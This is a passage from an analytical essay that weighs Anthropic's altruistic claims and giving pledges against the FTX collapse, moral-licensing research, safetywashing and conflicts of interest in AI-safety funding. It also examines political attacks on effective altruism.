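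The correction doesn't excuse the original promise. Anyone could have predicted in 2023 that rivals might not stop, and Anthropic could have put that condition in the first paragraph of its policy instead of a later footnote. A conditional promise would have impressed fewer people, but the stronger one harmed the employees, donors and policymakers who trusted Anthropic because they thought it had bound itself to stop.

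## Altruistic claims and how they can be misused

Altruistic framing presents a commercial or personal choice as a service to humanity. Anthropic's prospectus uses this framing often. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the capitalised term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit, appears 42 times in 318 pages. Anthropic also warned investors that it could not assure them it would achieve that purpose.

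Leaders use this kind of language in at least four ways.

- **Sincere explanation.** The leader is giving the real reason for a choice.
- **Self-justification.** The leader wants something for other reasons and finds an altruistic argument for it, often without noticing.
- **Recruitment and marketing.** The company talks about its mission because this attracts staff, customers or investors. What it says may still be true.
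- **Deliberate deception.** The leader knows the claim is false and wants other people to act on it.

### Why words are weak evidence

A chief executive who says that the company must stay at the frontier to make AI safe may believe it, may have come to believe it because it is convenient, may be saying it because engineers like hearing it, or may be lying. The statement can sound the same in all four cases. A company can also act from several motives at once. Fortune (2026) describes Claude Corps, a programme in which Anthropic pays people to work at non-profits and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant and free credits to use Claude. The programme may do a lot of good, and it will also get those organisations used to Anthropic's product.

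Companies sometimes deny that they benefit at all from the policies they support. When Anthropic explained its $20 million gift to Public First Action, it wrote that the policies it was supporting were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer". That fairly describes stricter rules for its own models, but the policies also included export controls on AI chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

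Anthropic tries to find out whether applicants care about its mission. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question probably puts off a few people who care only about money, but most applicants can guess what the company wants to hear.

An act can be much better evidence of a founder's sincerity than a statement. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a founder is sincere. If 90% of sincere founders and 80% of insincere ones would say they were working for humanity, hearing a founder say it raises that chance only to 53%. If 40% of sincere founders but only 5% of insincere ones would irrevocably give away most of their shares, seeing a founder do so raises the chance from 50% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but in general an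 act is good evidence if an insincere person would be unlikely to do it, usually because it requires a large sacrifice and is hard to undo.

A company can adopt an altruistic motto at almost no cost. Google featured "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, according to Boston 25 News. The motto was not legally binding, and critics say Google abandoned it. Even large donations can mislead if the donor is spending other people's money.

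### What happened at FTX

As a student, Sam Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill and took up his suggestion of earning to give. He worked at a trading firm, where by his own account he gave away about half his salary, and then founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He said he was getting rich to give nearly all his money away. His Future Fund, launched in February 2022, committed about $160 million within seven months, much of it for work on AI and other long-term risks.

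FTX told customers their deposits were safe while letting Alameda borrow them almost without limit. Alameda used the deposits for investments, property, political donations and loans to executives. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, FTX was about $8 billion short.

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, and that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand. The defence pointed out that customers would probably get their money back, partly because some of FTX's investments had done well, one of the best being its early stake in Anthropic. Kaplan said this did not justify a lighter sentence, comparing Bankman-Fried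 to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins.

The court did not have to decide whether Bankman-Fried's altruism was real. His former girlfriend Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total good they do, and thought that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit that view. Her account suggests that he used altruism to justify his conduct to himself. Soon after the collapse, he told a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, which suggests that he used it as marketing. He later said he had meant the way companies polish their image, not his charitable aims.

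Sam Bankman-Fried certainly deceived his customers, but he may have sincerely wanted to do good, and that could have made the fraud easier to excuse. His criminal trial didn't settle whether he was sincere, even with testimony from his closest colleagues, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to determine an AI chief executive's motives from essays and interviews.

### How effective altruists helped him

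Effective altruists supplied some of Alameda's first staff and lenders, and 80,000 Hours presented Bankman-Fried as a success story for earning to give. The movement's leaders also vouched for him. In 2022, when Elon Musk was preparing to buy Twitter, MacAskill suggested Bankman-Fried to him as a possible partner. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" After FTX collapsed, MacAskill accepted that it had gained goodwill from its association with his ideas, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

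Most customers probably chose FTX because of its advertising and famous backers, not its founder's ethics. The movement's endorsement of him mattered more to people who worked for him, lent to him or started charities that relied on his promises. TIME reported in 2023 that colleagues who left Alameda in 2018 had warned several of the movement's leaders that he was untrustworthy. FTX didn't exist yet when they left, so they could not have warned of fraud there, but the leaders should have been much slower to vouch for him.

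After the FTX fraud, Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Effective Ventures repaid about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022. MacAskill left its board, and the charity began turning its projects into separate organisations. KSL reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

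These reforms address money and legal responsibility better than they address praise. Effective Ventures did not publish the law firm's full report, so outsiders still lack a complete independent account of who received warnings and why they kept supporting him.

### How far an AI company resembles FTX

Like Bankman-Fried, Anthropic's founders have a reputation for altruism that attracts staff and early money, and many charities hope for their gifts. Staff, backers and charities in that position are slow to ask awkward questions. Bankman-Fried also had almost nobody above him who could stop him, and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of ordinary votes.

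But nobody has shown anything like FTX's fraud at Anthropic. The company took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, and it now has to publish its finances. Transformer notes that donations from Anthropic's staff would come from legitimately earned shares. Charities would therefore not have to return them if the AI boom collapsed, whereas many had to return grants from FTX.

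The more worrying resemblance is in attitudes to risk. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world, as long as winning would make the world more than twice as good. He was prosecuted because gambling with deposits was a crime, but the head of an AI company who took a similar gamble with a dangerous model might break no law.

### Does doing good make people behave worse?

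Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse later. If the effect is strong, founders who have promised to give away a fortune might allow themselves to take more risks.

A well-known experiment by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked students to write about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then to donate up to $10. Those who used flattering words offered $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for the neutral group and $5.30 for the unflattering one. But only 46 students took part, and Blanken and colleagues (2014) did not find the effect when they used much larger samples in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) also did not confirm a famous finding that people who buy environmentally friendly products are then more likely to cheat.

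Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations. In a typical experiment, about 62% of the people who had done something good would then behave worse than the average person who hadn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

That estimate is probably too high, because journals prefer striking results. The published studies had found larger effects than the unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, used two methods to correct for this. One reduced the effect to 0.18, and the other reduced it to about zero (−0.05).

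In a larger meta-analysis of 111 experiments, Rotella and colleagues (2025) also found an average effect of 0.18. The effect was 0.61 when somebody had watched the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. Perhaps people who have visibly done good expect others to forgive them more. If so, the main danger in a public pledge is that admirers become more lenient, as they did with Bankman-Fried.

These experiments are a poor basis for predicting how a chief executive will behave, because most of them look at how one small deed affects one small choice a few minutes later. They give no strong reason to think that generosity will corrupt Anthropic's founders, or any reason to scrutinize them less.

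### Safetywashing

Safetywashing is when a company claims or displays more concern for safety than its conduct supports. A company can do this without lying, by announcing something in good faith and then failing to do it.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general abilities. Many of the safety scores rose more or less automatically as models became more capable. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the better score as progress on safety without doing any safety work.

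Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful test case because Google's promise and its conduct are both public. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about how they assess and manage dangerous abilities in their models. On 25 March 2025, Google released the new model, which it called its most intelligent, and within days made it free to use. But it had not published a model card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. It published a six-page card on 16 April, which critics thought contained too little information to judge the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise.

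The accusation seems largely fair. Google got good publicity from the summit and the commercial benefit of a public launch, then used the word "experimental" to delay the openness it had promised. Labeling a publicly available model "experimental" doesn't make it less dangerous. Advertising tests that were never run would be a serious case, but this one is mild, because Google does appear to have run tests and it published something within about three weeks.

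### Anthropic's leaders and the EA label

Anthropic's leaders have also been accused of playing down a connection to effective altruism. In a 2025 Wired profile, Daniela Amodei said she was not the expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the label, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation.

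Critics found this hard to believe. A 2017 page about Daniela Amodei's wedding to Holden Karnofsky described them both as excited about effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the 10% pledge, and Askell was the 67th.

The innocent explanation is that people's views change and that having friends in a movement is different from belonging to it. Effective altruism also changed a great deal between 2017 and 2025. A company president may also hesitate to give thousands of employees a label that many of them would reject, especially when a journalist is looking for a contradiction. One Anthropic employee who does identify as an effective altruist thought the quotations were misleading on their own. The same employee considered Anthropic vastly closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organisations.

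On the strategic reading, Anthropic wanted to keep the benefits of its connection to effective altruism without the drawbacks. The movement had supplied the company with early investors, staff and trustees, but after FTX's collapse its name could put off customers and officials. That collapse can explain the interview, but the White House memo attacking the movement can't, because it came more than a year after the interview.

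The strategic reading explains her wording better. Amodei may well not identify with the term, but she is so close to the movement's leading figures that she must know far more about it than nearly anyone who reads Wired. She could have said that many people at Anthropic came from the movement, that its ideas had influenced the company and that she disagreed with some of them. The evasion was small, and it would be unfair to conclude from it that Anthropic lies about the safety of its models. Still, a candid answer would have done little harm, and readers could check the facts in minutes.

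### The giving promises

Anthropic's founders and staff have made some of the largest charitable promises in history, and the company has added its own. The table shows their value at the listing price of $83 a share.

| Promise | Shares | Value at $83 | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges of 80% | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Each founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion | Anthropic |
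| Company's matching gifts | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Employees who donate |
| Employees' own pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | Employees who donate |

The total is about $248 billion, and each $1 change in the share price changes it by about $3 billion. The price closed 17% above $83 on the first day, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that it had fallen below $83 within a week.

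The founders' pledges are the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*). Breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing, so it is better evidence of altruism than a motto, though an irrevocable gift would be much better evidence.

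The founders may have good reasons to wait before giving, such as tax or the difficulty of choosing charities well. The record of other technology executives gives some reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few of them have "actually managed to empty the safe". But the philosopher Leif Wenar, a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expected Anthropic's staff mostly to honour their pledges. The founders' first large transfers will be better evidence than either opinion.

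The Public Benefit Fund is firmer in one respect, because Anthropic has already set the shares aside. But *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, in The News International, describes the fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so for now it resembles a corporate budget more than an independent foundation. The fund may not pay for lobbying or political donations. If the board agrees, its stake could grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises another 50%. The first threshold is a share price of about $124.50.

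Anthropic has said little about how it will spend the money. In a blog post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*, it mentioned large donations to non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations", with people affected by changes in the labour market as its main example. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but would not get too excited until he saw evidence of what was happening, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "playing games".

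Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October, eight days before it published its prospectus. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, connects the announcement to the approaching stock market listing and to the public's growing hostility to AI. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show on its own that the fund is marketing, because a company about to sell shares has to tell buyers about such a plan. An independent board for the fund, with published accounts, would answer sceptics better than any statement of purpose.

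Employees have more say over the rest. About half of them take part in the matching programme. According to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, the company matches gifts from newer staff one to one and gifts from longer-serving staff three to one. It has reserved shares to match pledges made before 30 September, but charities will receive them only if the employees make the donations they pledged. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Some donations will go into accounts from which the donor can recommend grants years later, so a completed gift may not help anyone for some time.

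The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one Anthropic co-founder would donate to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children. The gift would help children, but it might also please a government that had spent months attacking the company.

### Paying the people who judge AI companies

TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to groups connected to effective altruism and to AI safety research. Some of those groups test Anthropic's models, review its risk reports or campaign for laws that would restrict it. If 3% of the promised $248 billion went to AI safety groups, they would receive about $7.4 billion. Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant funder, has directed just over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

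Donations from Anthropic's employees could discourage criticism of the company even if nobody there threatened a critic. Donors favor groups whose work makes sense to them, and people who have chosen to work at Anthropic will rarely be drawn to groups that want it to stop. Groups that design evaluations for companies to use may therefore grow much faster than groups like PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. A researcher at one of the growing groups might hesitate to publish findings that would damage Anthropic, or might never look for them.

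The existing funders have ties to Anthropic as well. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have moved their early stake in the company to a non-profit so that they do not profit personally, but a conflict of interest remains because their causes still gain when Anthropic's value rises. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A grantmaker can have many other reasons to turn down a campaign group, so the refusal doesn't prove her charge, but the financial tie means outsiders can no longer easily rule it out.

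Anthropic's current scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review it. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, compared non-profits' policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from AI companies' staff.

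METR's approach is the clearest remedy for groups that judge companies directly. But a group with such a rule has to find money elsewhere, while less careful rivals can hire more people. Governments could fund evaluations by charging every frontier developer a fee, and let a public body choose the evaluators so that no company could reward a lenient one. This would need a law, and a government hostile to AI safety could misuse the power.

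Donors can act sooner. They could give to a pooled fund whose managers own no AI shares, and let those managers support critics the donors would not have chosen. Grants lasting five or ten years would also help, because a group that already has its money can publish bad news without fearing for next year's budget. Donors who mainly want to do good could avoid most of the problem by paying for malaria nets instead. Disclosure should accompany all of these, though it is the weakest remedy on its own.

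### "Effective altruist" as an accusation

Financial ties and friendships are good reasons to check what someone says, but some of the movement's opponents point to those ties instead of checking. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) describes as his name for a supposed $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruists. In September 2026, Khaleej Times reports, the White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families". The memo also called the movement globalist and cult-like, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, and official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

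One way to judge such attacks is to remove the label and see what argument remains. Some effective altruists fund work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, which people can reasonably find odd, but this has no bearing on whether AI agents can break into computers.

Other attacks contain a claim that readers can check. Erwin argues in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* that the movement would let China win. Yet Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement, has lobbied to keep advanced chips out of China. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Apart from the insult, he is complaining that a small group claims special knowledge of the future and wants to restrict everyone else for their own good. That is a serious objection that supporters of Amodei's proposals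 should answer.

The Stanford Review, a student publication, made the most elaborate case that the events of summer 2026 were a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win support for slowing AI down. Its evidence includes who had accounts on the movement's discussion forum, who funded whom and even whom one researcher had dated. It also found that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online.

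The article usefully reports that several groups that warned about AI that summer had the same funders, and that Coxon had arranged publicity in advance. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and planning an announcement doesn't make it false. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in that started the alarm. The article also describes the employees' letter as a call to slow AI down, but the letter asked for the tools to do so later. The article concedes that the proposed measures "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk". The important question is whether they would, and listing the proposers' friends doesn't help answer it.

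The attacks also make the movement more evasive. Leaders who expect opponents to use any connection against them have a reason to play their connections down, and those connections then look like secrets when opponents find them.

The movement's defenders can make a similar mistake. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer replied to the administration by listing what effective altruists have achieved. He cited GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion donors have sent to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. That is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the movement is a cult or a fraud, but it doesn't show that effective altruists are right about AI.
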